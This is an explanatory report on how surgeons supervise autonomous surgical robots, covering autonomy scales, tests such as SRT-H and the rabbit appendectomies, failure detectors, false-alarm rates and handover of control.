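# Human supervision of robot surgeons through remote video, augmented reality and virtual reality

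## What it means to supervise a robot surgeon

A surgical robot is a set of motorised arms that hold a camera and instruments inside a patient's body or against it. In most robotic operations, a surgeon sits at a control desk, called the console, and the arms reproduce the surgeon's hand movements. Research groups have also built robots that use machine-learning software to carry out whole steps of an operation while a surgeon watches and can take over. Watching a robot operate is a different job from operating, and surgeons, engineers and regulators have only begun to define it.

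In gallbladder removal, for example, a surgeon or robot must close and cut two small tubes before taking the organ out: the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery, which supplies blood. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a collection of recordings on pig organs for training robots, breaks this stage into 17 tasks. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, places two clips low on the first tube and a third near its top, cuts the tube, and then does the same on the second. Suppose a robot has brought its clip applier up to the duct and the jaws are open around it. A policy, the learned program that turns camera images into motion, controls the robot while a surgeon watches on a screen with both hands off the controls.

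A surgeon supervising a robot has four tasks: monitoring, verifying, approving and intervening. Monitoring means keeping track of where the instruments are, which step the robot has reached and whether anything has started to bleed. Verifying is narrower and harder. For example, the supervisor must confirm from the anatomy that the tube in the jaws is the cystic duct and that nothing else is caught with it, because the robot's own label for the step may be wrong. Approving means deciding whether to let the jaws close. Intervening, which may be necessary at any point, means stopping the arm, correcting it with a command, or taking over the instruments and finishing by hand. *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* (Cho, Zou and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as monitoring, verifying and intervening. Approval is listed separately here because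 some robots wait for a human to accept a plan before they act.

A supervisor can do one of these well and still fail at another. Someone can watch attentively and still mistake one tube for the other, or see the mistake and reach the pedal too late. If the robot waits for approval, the supervisor can take as long as they want to decide, but they have to intervene quickly when the arm is already moving. Axel Krieger, whose group at Johns Hopkins University built the gallbladder robot SRT-H, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the team ran the robot quite slowly so that people could step in.

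Deciding whether to intervene is harder when a robot can correct its own errors. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025), which concerns an autonomous robot working on pig tissue outside the body, includes a video in which the applier reaches for both tubes at once before the software redirects it to one. A supervisor who saw this error would have to judge immediately whether the robot was about to correct it.

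Some of the checking also has to happen before the first clip. Hansen and colleagues excluded roughly 10% of their tissue samples because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. A policy trained only on the rest has no examples of such patients, so somebody in charge of the operation has to recognise them.

### Who moves the instruments

In teleoperation, a human controls every movement of the robot from a console, which may be in the same room or far away. It is usually called telesurgery when the surgeon and patient are at different sites, but distance alone does not make the robot autonomous.

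Under shared control, surgeon and robot act on the same instrument at the same time. According to *A Timeline of Clinical Applications of Robots in Cranial Neurosurgery*, shared control is most commonly used to steady the surgeon's hand. In *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, Colan, Davila and colleagues (2025) also count virtual fixtures as shared control. These are software boundaries that guide a tool or keep it out of a forbidden region. Under supervised autonomy, the robot carries out a step by itself while a human watches, approves and can take over. Full autonomy would need no human.

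Writers use these terms inconsistently. The *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (2026) calls shared control the most realistic model for the near term, but it describes robots executing predefined subtasks while surgeons supervise and intervene, which this report calls supervised autonomy. Its near-term candidates are constrained tasks such as moving the camera, placing needles, cutting bone and suturing along a set path. It places soft-tissue dissection and bleeding control later because they require judgement about context.

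The neurosurgery *Timeline* uses an older sense of "supervision", from a 2005 classification in which a supervisory-controlled robot follows a plan that the surgeon fixed before the operation. The surgeon can review that plan at leisure and then watch for departures from it. A policy like the one that drives SRT-H generates its movements during the operation from what the camera shows, so there is no complete path to inspect beforehand. The supervisor approves something closer to an intention, such as clipping a duct at a given spot, than to a motion, and this shifts work from approval to monitoring.

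### The autonomy levels

Most writers cite the scale of robot autonomy in *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017), a two-page editorial. The editorial took the idea from scales for self-driving cars and offered six levels as one possible framework.

| Level | What the robot does | The human's task |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No autonomy | Follows commands, as in teleoperation | Controls every movement |
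| 1. Robot assistance | Guides or restrains movements | Keeps continuous control, with mechanical help |
| 2. Task autonomy | Performs one task, such as a running suture | Starts the task, monitors, intervenes if necessary |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Proposes strategies and performs the task | Selects or approves the strategy |
| 4. High autonomy | Makes medical decisions during the operation | Supervises, as a senior surgeon supervises a trainee |
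| 5. Full autonomy | Performs the entire operation | None |

The human's role changes most between Levels 1 and 2, where continuous control gives way to separate decisions to start the robot, let it run or stop it. Yang and colleagues allow a Level 3 robot to perform its task without close oversight, so the surgeon may watch less than at Level 2 but give an approval that matters more. The clipping robot would be at Level 2 if the surgeon pointed to the duct and told it to begin, and nearer Level 3 if the robot itself chose the duct and the clip positions and asked for consent.

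For *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) screened 37,981 records from US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) databases, which they last searched on 11 December 2023. They found 49 surgical robots cleared since 2015, of which 42 had Level 1 autonomy, four had Level 2, three had Level 3 and none had Level 4 or 5. The three Level 3 robots mill bone for joint replacement, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. Only 19 of the 49 robots, including all three at Level 3, had clinical test data accompanying their clearance. The count is now three years old and covers only the United States.

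It also uses a different scale, and a level number means little unless the scale is named. Lee and colleagues put teleoperated robots at Level 1, while Yang and colleagues put the same machines at Level 0, which is why *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at Level 0. That difference is only in the numbering, but there is real disagreement about the higher levels. *Surgery 4.0* grades robotic bone milling as Level 4, one level higher than Lee and colleagues do, although both describe a surgeon who approves a plan and then watches the robot carry it out. Another scale, in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, uses "supervised autonomy" only for Level 3, although the term ordinarily covers most of Levels 2 to 4.

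The division of labour can be described more informatively by asking who performs each of four functions: generating an option, selecting it, executing it and monitoring the result. A technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, recommends this approach. For the clip on the duct, the robot generates and executes, the surgeon selects, and both may monitor. The answers can change from one step to the next. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* makes the related point that autonomy in surgery rarely applies to a whole procedure. During one procedure, a robot may steer its own camera and place clips under supervision, and the surgeon may do all the dissection.

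### Where the supervisor sits, and what the supervisor sees

A supervisor at the bedside can reach the patient and insert an instrument by hand. A supervisor at a console in the operating room already holds the robot's controls and can talk to the team. Medtronic (2026) advertises the open console of its Hugo robot as a way to connect the surgeon with the staff and the patient. A supervisor at another site relies entirely on the link to observe and act. Kelly (2026), in *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?*, describes telesurgery in which the surgeon is often hundreds of miles from the patient. Supervision from another site requires a bedside surgeon, a qualified surgeon next to the patient who can continue the operation if the link or the robot fails.

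The simplest display is flat video on a monitor, which everyone in the room can watch but gives little sense of depth. A stereo console shows each eye a separate picture, so the surgeon sees the tissue in three dimensions. Augmented reality (AR) overlays computer graphics, such as the outline of a tumour from a scan, on the view of the real patient. In virtual reality (VR), a headset replaces the wearer's view of their surroundings with a computer-generated or transmitted scene. Mixed reality is a loose term for displays that combine real and computer-generated views, including AR. FDA's *Augmented Reality and Virtual Reality in Medical Devices* similarly describes AR as overlaying digital images on the real world or mixing them with it.

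The categories overlap in practice. The people who recorded demonstrations for *ImitateCholec* sat at a teleoperation console and wore a VR headset that showed live stereo video of the tissue. A centre line and two boxes were overlaid on the video to show where the instruments should start, so the VR headset worked like an AR display.

Such graphics can mislead if they are in the wrong place. Registration is the alignment of scans, plans and instruments with the patient's body. Overlays that show hidden anatomy depend on it, and so do robots that follow a plan made on a scan. Cho and colleagues point out that current robots typically carry out such plans without any independent check of the registration, so an error will misplace the instrument or implant unless the system or the operator detects it. If the robot and the overlay use the same faulty registration, the instrument will arrive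 exactly at the drawn target and the picture will look correct, so the supervisor can detect the error only by checking against the tissue itself.

### Practice in late 2026

Surgeons still control the robots that hospitals use for soft tissue. With the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive, the surgeon moves the camera and instruments from a console and remains responsible for the procedure, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*. In November 2026 the FDA cleared Medtronic's Hugo, also controlled by a surgeon at a console, for gallbladder removal and other general surgery. Autonomous surgery on soft tissue with learned policies is still preclinical, meaning it is done on animals or on tissue outside a living body.

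Some surgical robots already work autonomously under supervision, so the common claim that a surgeon controls every movement of every surgical robot is too strong. Science Friday made that claim in 2025, when almost a quarter of operations in the United States used robots. Bone-milling robots have cut on their own for years, and so have the lasers that reshape the eye, which run a programmed sequence once the surgeon has set the parameters. These machines work on tissue that stays still or that they can hold still, unlike a gallbladder, which moves each time the robot pulls on it.

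On 23 July 2026, Intuitive (2026) announced a five-layer plan, with each layer building on the one before: good data, meaningful insights, guidance during the operation, augmented dexterity and, finally, supervised autonomy. The company calls the final layer a longer-term vision and gives no date for it. In the same announcement, it presented telesurgery separately, with a demonstration between California and Georgia on a tissue model, and said the software was still in development and not for sale anywhere. A surgeon would need both supervised autonomy and telesurgery to supervise an autonomous robot in another city.

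The FDA has started to consider autonomous and remote capabilities together. Kelly's *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (2026) reported in September that the agency also planned a workshop on robots with autonomous or remote capabilities. FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) gives the workshop dates as 2–3 December.

### Why anyone wants remote supervision

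The usual reasons for having surgeons supervise robots are a shortage of surgeons and the distance between surgeons and patients. Hansen and colleagues cite a forecast that the United States will lack about 20,000 general surgeons by 2030. Krieger expects each surgeon's caseload to double within ten years, and hopes that surgeons who only have to watch during parts of an operation will be less tired late in the day. *Palpation sensing for robotic-assisted surgery* argues that without more autonomy the human operator will remain the limiting factor. Intuitive describes bringing specialised surgical experience to patients closer to home, and *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* also mentions emergencies and places where no expert surgeon is available.

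The argument from distance is better supported than the argument from shortage. A remote link clearly can bring a specialist to a patient who would otherwise travel, and the remaining questions are about safety and cost. Remote supervision eases a shortage only if it takes less of the surgeon's time than operating does, or if one supervisor can look after several robots. Telesurgery moves a surgeon's work without reducing it, and a supervisor who has to watch one robot without a break is as busy as a surgeon who operates. Having a surgeon at the bedside also reduces any time saved. UA.News' *Florida surgeon removes patient’s prostate from 35 miles away* reports that a second surgeon was beside the patient during that teleoperated procedure. That arrangement brings in scarce expertise but uses two surgeons for one operation.

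### Supervision as part of a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For the clipping robot, it would specify the operation, patients, room and staff, and give evidence for each step of the argument that the risk of harm is acceptable under these conditions.

The argument that a surgical robot is safe usually relies partly on human supervision, because it is very hard to show that a robot working alone will almost never err, and much easier to promise that a surgeon will catch its errors. Existing clearances already rely on supervision. Lee and colleagues observe that Level 2 and Level 3 robots limit risk by requiring the surgeon to review and decide what the robot should do, but they doubt that this will be enough at higher levels. To make the promise specific, *The robotic PIANO* asks that every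 automated function come with its conditions of use, its failure modes, a handover plan, override rights and a named, accountable supervisor.

A supervisor adds protection only by catching errors that the robot misses, and in keyhole surgery both depend on the same camera. Blood on the lens degrades the image for the robot's policy and the supervising surgeon at the same time, just when it is easiest to clip the wrong tube.

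## Tests of autonomous robots on tissue and live animals

How much a supervisor has to catch depends on how often the robot makes mistakes and what those mistakes look like. Engineers have recorded both in tests on dead tissue, live animals and plastic models, and in simulators. The robots in these tests moved by themselves, so the results apply to supervised autonomy, not to teleoperated robots or software that only advises a surgeon.

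### STAR and the fixed plan

The best-known early robot of this kind is the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, which in 2022 stitched bowel together inside a living animal. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a product of engineered planners and markers. Its software had not learned to sew from examples. A news summary of later work, *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, adds that hand-written rules moved the robot from one state to the next, and that a special endoscope tracked near-infrared markers on the tissue so the software could plan stitches on a three-dimensional surface.

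*Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes how STAR blended surgeon and machine control, with the balance depending on how certain the software was. A surgeon could in principle also inspect the planned stitches before the needle moved. STAR needed a highly controlled setting and a rigid plan, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*. SRT-H, the gallbladder robot from the same research programme, needs neither, according to heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently*, but it also has no finished plan for anyone to inspect.

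### SRT-H on eight gallbladders

SRT-H divides the work between two learned policies. Every three seconds, the high-level policy takes the five latest frames from the endoscope and produces a one-sentence instruction for the current task, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. It also produces a corrective instruction, such as moving the right gripper away from the camera, and a yes-or-no flag for whether a correction is needed. The flag determines which of the two instructions the low-level policy receives. The low-level policy combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and from two small cameras on the robot's wrists, and generates roughly the next two seconds of movement for the arms.

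If the clip applier overshoots the duct, repeating the instruction to place a clip would not help much, because the tool is already past the place where a clip could go. Instead, the high-level policy raises a correction flag and instructs the low-level policy to make a small movement back. Once the applier is in a reasonable position, the high-level policy lowers the flag and the clipping task resumes. According to the *SRT-H* project page, the people who recorded the training data taught this by deliberately staging errors, such as missed grasps or misaligned grippers, and then demonstrating how to recover. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gallbladder data contain 16,506 recordings, about 18 hours in all.

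The two policies communicate in ordinary sentences, so a surgeon can supply a sentence too. Cosmos gives the example of telling the robot to move its left arm a bit to the left. This is a mild intervention, because the robot keeps control of the instruments and the surgeon changes only its next action. It takes at least as long as speaking the sentence, which is fast enough to correct a misplaced clip applier but much too slow for a torn artery.

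The team tested the robot on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, none of which had been used in training. It completed all 17 tasks on every gallbladder without anyone steering it. People loaded new clips and exchanged the clip applier for the scissors, and the robot paused automatically while they did so. This pause is the only routine stop in the published procedure, and it gives a supervisor a convenient moment to look at the anatomy.

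The robot corrected itself about six times per gallbladder, according to ZME Science, so a supervisor would have seen nearly 50 mistakes over the eight procedures, all of which the robot fixed. Stepping in each time would have been unnecessary. Self-correction makes the robot more reliable, but it also leads supervisors to see errors as harmless, and one who had learned to wait would be late in responding to the first mistake the robot did not correct.

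*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the high-level policy predicted the next task correctly 97% of the time, the flag for whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, and the right correction, out of 18 possible movements, 70% of the time. At one prediction every three seconds, 95% accuracy means about one wrong flag a minute. All eight procedures still succeeded, so most of these errors must have been harmless or short-lived. The weakness is that the same policy both selects the task and detects errors in it, using the same endoscope frames, so there is no reason to expect it to raise the flag if it mistakes the artery for the duct.

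In a preliminary comparison, SRT-H took nearly 41% longer than an expert surgeon, though its instruments travelled less and moved more smoothly. The comparison was a little artificial because the researchers had modified the instruments to perform the motions without clipping or cutting, so that the surgeon and robot could work on the same tissue. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether supervised autonomy would save operating time.

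Eight procedures of 17 tasks each make 136 consecutive successes, which is impressive for soft tissue but far too few to establish a low failure rate. Even a small risk of failure in each task adds up over a long procedure. If each task succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 17 would succeed in only 84% of procedures.

Zbinden and colleagues write that more trials are hard to run because each needs calibrated cameras and a manual reset, laboratories have few robots, and work on animal tissue needs approvals. Their alternative is a learned simulator, a video model that generates the next frames in response to a policy's movements, so that researchers can test the policy on generated video. On suturing pads, success rates in the simulator closely tracked those of the real robot, but the gallbladder results were only preliminary. The gallbladder recordings used to train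 the simulator included successes and recoveries but no outright failures. A simulator trained without examples of a badly placed surgical clip may not generate one where it would really occur, so it is better suited to choosing between policies than to estimating how often one would harm a patient.

### Appendectomy in four live rabbits

Yee and colleagues moved from dead tissue to living animals, and to cutting with electricity. Their robot had two general-purpose arms holding ordinary keyhole instruments, a grasper and a dissector that cut tissue by heating it with an electric current. To collect training data, a surgeon removed the appendix from four rabbits by hand, using instruments fitted with small sensors. This produced 849 usable recordings, a little over two hours in total. The resulting policy used the endoscope picture and the position of each instrument to generate movements,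 and it controlled when the current came on.

Before any animal work, the group compared 31 designs of the policy in a simulator. The comparison showed that a policy can imitate a surgeon's recorded movements more accurately and still be less safe when its own movements determine what happens next. As the group let more of the image-processing network adapt to the surgical data, the policy's error on held-out recordings, the usual measure of quality, fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry port rose from 6% to 69%. Each percentage is based on only 16 runs, but the direction is clear enough.

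In each of four more rabbits, the surgeon placed the instruments and did a hand-over check, comparing six readings, three for each arm, with the range found in the demonstrations. The surgeon then gave control to the policy and pressed a key at the start of each phase: approaching with the grasper, lifting the appendix, approaching with the dissector, and cutting. The surgeon could take back control at any moment.

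As a safeguard, the current came on only if the policy's signal passed a threshold, the policy requested current twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed, the system was armed and an operator's interlock allowed it. Other software would stop an arm that came too close to its joint limits, and would abort the run if an instrument shaft strayed more than 5 mm from its entry point in the abdominal wall.

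| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-over readings within the demonstrated range | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | Not reported |
| Time under the policy's control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | None |
| Time with the current on | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | None |
| Result | Completed | Completed | Completed | Arm stopped at hand-over; surgeon finished by hand |

In the three completed operations, the policy went from the first approach to the energised cut without the surgeon touching the instruments. The shafts strayed by at most 0.84 mm, and all the deviations beyond the 5 mm limit that day occurred while a human was teleoperating. All four animals were alive and apparently well a week later.

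The failed run ended before the policy had moved anything. A robot arm can hold an instrument in the same place with its joints bent in different ways, and the left arm was in an awkward configuration at hand-over. The software that enforces the joint limits, which Yee and colleagues call a governor, stopped it. This was the right outcome, but a supervisor watching only the endoscope picture would have had trouble predicting the problem, because the picture shows the instrument tips and not the arms outside the body. Somebody in the room then had to finish the operation by hand.

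Two of the three successful runs began with two of the six readings outside the demonstrated range. The hand-over check therefore informed the surgeon's judgement but did not prevent a run from starting. These runs may have succeeded because the range was too narrow or because the policy coped with an unfamiliar start, but three animals are too few to tell which. A hospital would need a rule for what to do when only four of the six readings are within range.

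With the keypress, the surgeon both gave permission and identified the phase, which the policy needed to perform well. The group had built software to recognise the phase from the video, but with the endoscope used on the live animals, it agreed with the surgeon at only 24.6% of the policy's steps. In the simulator, using a recogniser of this kind reduced the share of runs that reached the appendix and safely closed the jaws on it from 81% to 25%. Nobody tested the effect of a mistaken keypress, but the simulator results suggest it could be severe.

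The safeguards on the current confirm that the jaws are closed, as they were in every sample taken while the policy was cutting. They do not check what is between the jaws, so only the surgeon could make sure it was the appendix and nothing else.

### Robots that assist a working surgeon

Other robots have worked inside living bodies on tasks where mistakes are easier to undo. In an earlier study that Yee and colleagues describe, robots using policies trained in simulation held tissue aside, picked up gauze and placed clips in a live animal, all without electricity. *Long-Short Term Agents for Pure-Vision Bronchoscopy Robotic Autonomy* (2026) describes a software agent that steers a flexible scope through the airways using only the camera picture. Its developers made each step last three seconds to keep the scope slow enough to protect the tissue, which also gives the person watching some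 time to object. The agent needed about as many actions as expert clinicians. It advanced more slowly than a junior surgeon but made sideways adjustments faster, since the surgeon hesitated at these points.

*An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* reports a robot that controlled the camera throughout complete soft-tissue operations in living subjects. Surgeons had better views and reported a lower workload than with human assistance. Camera control is much easier to supervise than clipping an artery, because the operating surgeon notices a bad view at once and a bad view rarely injures anyone directly.

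A surgeon working beside a robot can compensate for its small errors. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a cheap robot arm to grasp the loose thread after each stitch and pull it taut on a silicone pad. Working alone on a stationary thread, their four policies succeeded in 50% to 75% of attempts. The best policy completed 23 of 25 stitches when it worked alongside a surgeon who was sewing. Part of the improvement came from the surgeon, who could nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as one would for a human assistant. In the two failures, the gripper was so far off that the surgeon had to let go of an instrument to correct it. A supervisor with both hands off the controls cannot make these small corrections, so success rates from side-by-side work are a poor guide to how a robot would perform under remote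 supervision.

### Bleeding, anatomy and human patients

Tissue outside the body does not bleed or move with breathing. The SRT-H team imitated blood with red dye, which was new to the policy, and the robot still performed well. This tested whether a change of colour would confuse the robot, but not what happens when blood wells up faster than suction removes it, hiding its source and leaving less time to respond as the bleeding continues. The rabbits did have circulating blood, but three completed cuts do not show what the policy would do after a cut that bled heavily. Handling heavy bleeding would require a policy trained to control it or a human who takes over quickly enough. Experiments on takeover address the second possibility.

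Unusual anatomy is a separate problem, because a robot may perform well on anatomy that resembles its training data and badly on the rest. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of this effect. The researchers trained software to steer a wire and a catheter from a vein in the neck to a large vein at the top of the brain, where doctors can place electrodes without opening the skull. They trained it entirely in simulation, on one set of veins that they stretched, bent and rescaled to create variety. They then tested it on a second set.

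On the first and more winding part of the route, simulated success fell from 85.6% in the familiar veins to 42.0% in the new ones, compared with a fall from 98.4% to 91.6% on the second part. Artificial variety had evidently not prepared the software for a differently shaped junction. A real robot, working under X-ray in printed models of both sets, reached the target in 14 of 20 runs. In one failure the wire entered the vein on the wrong side of the neck, and in others it became stuck. The controller received only the positions of three points near the wire's tip and the location of the target. It did not receive the X-ray picture or the shape of the vessels, so a human watching the screen had information that the robot lacked. This is the strongest case for supervision, unlike that of the gallbladder robot, which depends on the same endoscope as its supervisor.

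Changes unrelated to the patient can also lower a robot's success rate. When Wang and colleagues removed the blue surgical drape from around their silicone pad and exposed the cluttered laboratory, one policy fell from 65% success to 10%, and in 90% of attempts it made no coherent movement towards the thread. The best policy fell from 75% to 50%. Moving a robot to an operating room in another hospital would change its surroundings more than removing the drape did.

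Neither SRT-H nor the rabbit policy has operated on a patient. Gallbladders that need removing are often inflamed or stuck to nearby tissue, whereas laboratory animals are usually healthy. A test on four rabbits in a single day also cannot represent the range of human bodies. Robots that already cut autonomously in people, such as those that mill bone, follow a plan made in advance, so their results cannot be used to predict how a learned policy would perform on soft tissue.

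### How a failure detector works

A robot will sometimes meet a situation it cannot handle, so it helps to detect failures early. A failure detector is software that runs alongside the robot's policy, estimates whether the operation is going wrong, and warns the supervisor or stops the robot. Training a detector on examples of failure is difficult because surgical failures are scarce and a new one may not resemble any of them. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a detector trained only on examples of success.

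Its core is a world model, a network that has learned how the camera picture normally changes when the robot moves. Given the last four camera frames, in compressed form, and the four movements the policy has just commanded, the model predicts the range of pictures that would normally come next. If the robot closes its gripper on a needle and lifts, the needle should rise with it. If the needle stays on the table, the new picture may look ordinary by itself, but it doesn't match what should follow that command.

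To turn this into a number, Huang and colleagues reverse the process by which the model gradually transforms random noise into pictures. They start from the picture that arrived and work back to the noise that would have produced it. This noise is close to the centre of the bell curve that the model started from if the picture is normal, and far from the centre if it is abnormal. The score is the square of that distance, measured in units of the curve's width.

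For each task, the researchers record the highest score in each of 19 successful runs of the policy and set the threshold at the highest of those 19 peaks. If a new successful run is of the same kind as the other 19, its peak is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so the chance that it ranks highest and triggers a false alarm is at most one in 20, or 5%. This guarantee holds only while future runs resemble the original 19. A different hospital, camera or type of patient could invalidate it without anyone noticing.

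Huang and colleagues tested the detector on four tasks. Two were simulated: picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post. In the other two, a real robot working on synthetic tissue pulled back tissue and inserted a small tube. The test set contained 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. They separately evaluated a camera on the robot's wrist and a fixed camera overlooking the scene.

| Type of failure | Examples | Detected, wrist camera | Detected, fixed camera |
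|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | Dropped needle, insecure grip | 96.7% | 24.4% |
| Position | Ring not lined up with the post | 82.0% | 18.0% |
| Disturbed scene | Tissue shifts, stray needle appears | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Camera or movement fault | Blood over the lens, frozen picture | 99.0% | 55.0% |
| All failures | | 95.6% | 46.2% |
| False alarms in successful runs | | 2.5% | 0% |

Both of the wrist camera's false alarms came from the ring task. The detector caught 18 of the 20 insecure needle grasps from the wrist camera but none from the fixed camera. This gap is the most important result for surgery, because surgeons usually see a keyhole operation through a single endoscope that overlooks the field, which is more like the fixed camera than one a few centimetres from the gripper. To get the wrist camera's result, a hospital would have to put an extra camera inside the patient.

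The researchers induced most of the failures, for example by forcing the gripper open or altering the picture. The wrist camera caught 98.7% of these but only 87.8% of the 90 failures that the policy produced by itself, which are the kind a patient would be exposed to.

Simulated blood on the lens, a digital overlay of droplets and blur, triggered an alarm within a tenth of a second in all 40 runs, from either camera. A human would presumably notice it just as quickly. The alarm is useful as a warning that the picture has become unreliable, but it does not show the supervisor where the instrument is.

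The wrist-camera detector took an average of 0.98 seconds to raise an alarm across all the failures it caught, and 3.44 seconds when the run had begun with the needle in an unfamiliar position. The supervisor's reaction time adds to this delay.

A general-purpose AI model did much worse as a monitor. Huang and colleagues gave the model a description of the task and its possible failures, along with the video at one frame per second. It detected about a fifth of the failures and raised false alarms in 12.5% to 16.2% of successful runs, depending on the camera.

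### When the detector leaves the simulator

Robertshaw and colleagues used a different kind of detector on their blood-vessel robot, trained on failed runs as well as successful ones. It estimated the probability that the robot would fail within the next 20 control steps and displayed a warning when this reached 50%. If the estimate stayed above 80% for six steps in a row, the system could withdraw the wire a short way by itself.

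In simulation, the detector caught between 99.3% and 100% of failures, depending on the route and the veins, typically about three seconds before they happened. It raised false alarms in 0.8% to 6.7% of successful runs. Unlike the gallbladder policy, the controller failed more often in new veins, but the detector still recognised the failures.

On the physical robot, the estimated risk still rose before failures, but it also rose during successful runs. In those runs, the average estimate was above the 50% warning line for much of the later stretch of the first part of the route, and it climbed to between 40% and 60% on the second part. The real wire moved more slowly and met more friction than the simulated one, and Robertshaw and colleagues suspect that ordinary physical movement resembled the beginning of a simulated failure. Twenty physical runs are too few to estimate the false-alarm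 rate reliably, but it was plainly much higher than in simulation.

Automatic withdrawal makes false alarms more harmful, because moving the wire can scrape the wall of a vein, while a false warning on a display only wastes the supervisor's attention. The researchers did not test the system without automatic withdrawal, so its benefit is unknown. They recommend requiring an operator to switch it on and then supervise it.

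### Why most alarms may be false

Even a detector that keeps its laboratory performance can produce mostly false alarms, because failures should be rare in a robot good enough for patients. Huang and colleagues' wrist-camera detector had a 95.6% detection rate and a 2.5% false-alarm rate per run. If a robot performed a surgical task 10,000 times and failed once in every 1,000 runs, a detector with those rates would catch nearly all of the 10 failures but also raise about 250 false alarms during the 9,990 successful runs. The supervisor would hear about 260 alarms, of which about 10 would be real.

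| How often the robot fails | Real alarms in 10,000 runs | False alarms in 10,000 runs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 10 | 956 | 225 | 81% |
| 1 run in 100 | 96 | 248 | 28% |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 10 | 250 | 4% |

The share of alarms that are real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of runs that fail, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. In the laboratory test, four runs in five were failures, so 306 of the 308 alarms were real. The detector would look excellent to its developers, but a surgeon would find it unreliable if failures were much rarer in practice, because a larger share of its alarms would be false.

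False alarms become more likely as the number of steps grows. If each of the 17 gallbladder tasks had an independent 2.5% chance of a false alarm, about 35% of good procedures would include at least one.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures, and guaranteeing a low false-alarm rate takes many successful runs. If one run in 1,000 fails, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to roughly 0.1% for half of all alarms to be real. Under the calibration rule that uses the highest peak, 19 successful runs are enough to guarantee a rate of 5%. Guaranteeing 0.1% takes about 1,000 successful runs for every task, while the SRT-H test, with its eight gallbladders, would provide eight.

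The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what each alarm makes people do, and on whether they still look properly after many false ones. A surgeon might gladly accept 25 unnecessary alarms to prevent one severed bile duct if each meant only a few seconds' pause to look again before an irreversible cut. The same rate would be intolerable if each alarm stopped the robot halfway through a movement or forced the surgeon to take over.

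### What happens after the alarm

An alarm helps only if a person or machine can then correct the problem. The most detailed figures on this come from outside surgery. In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, supervise a robot policy in 200 simulated kitchen scenes. The model checked progress from the camera images. If the robot stalled or went for the wrong object, the model first reworded the instruction. If that failed, it could briefly take over the arm and then hand back control. This resembles a surgeon correcting SRT-H by voice before taking the controls.

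Supervision raised the success rate from 57.5% to 70.5%. With supervision, the policy succeeded in 37 of the 85 scenes it had failed alone, but failed in 11 of the 115 it had completed alone. The supervising model intervened in all 11, but its interventions may not have caused the failures, because the same 11 scenes also failed in a control condition in which software only repeated the original instruction at intervals.

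The system often failed to recover from errors. In a separate check with a different supervising model, 22 of 35 failed attempts at a skill were still unfinished after the model intervened. Some corrective grasps missed. In other cases, the policy could not find its target from the new position after control returned to it. Problems with the fourth rabbit also arose during a transfer of control.

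Shen and colleagues also work out when supervision does more good than harm. A policy that already succeeds 95% of the time gains from their supervisor only if at least 98% of its good runs still succeed under supervision. This margin shrinks as the robot improves. If a robot fails once in 1,000 runs and the supervisor rescues the same 43.5% of failures, supervision does net harm once it spoils more than about one good run in 2,300. This limit assumes that a spoiled run is as bad as a failed one. In surgery it often would not be, since an unnecessary pause is far less serious than a cut duct, but an unnecessary takeover in the middle of a cut could be just as bad.

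The kitchen robot also had plenty of time. Waiting for the supervising model's answers took up 87% of the running time.

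## Experiments on whether people catch the AI's mistakes

A human check makes a robot safer only if the human rejects bad actions more often than good ones. Researchers have tested this by showing people a machine's output, some of it deliberately wrong, and counting how often they accept it. In almost all of these experiments, the AI only advises a person who is making a decision about a picture. In the few studies closest to supervised autonomy, people approve the alignment that a robot would use to place a needle or an implant. None of the subjects supervised a robot working on tissue.

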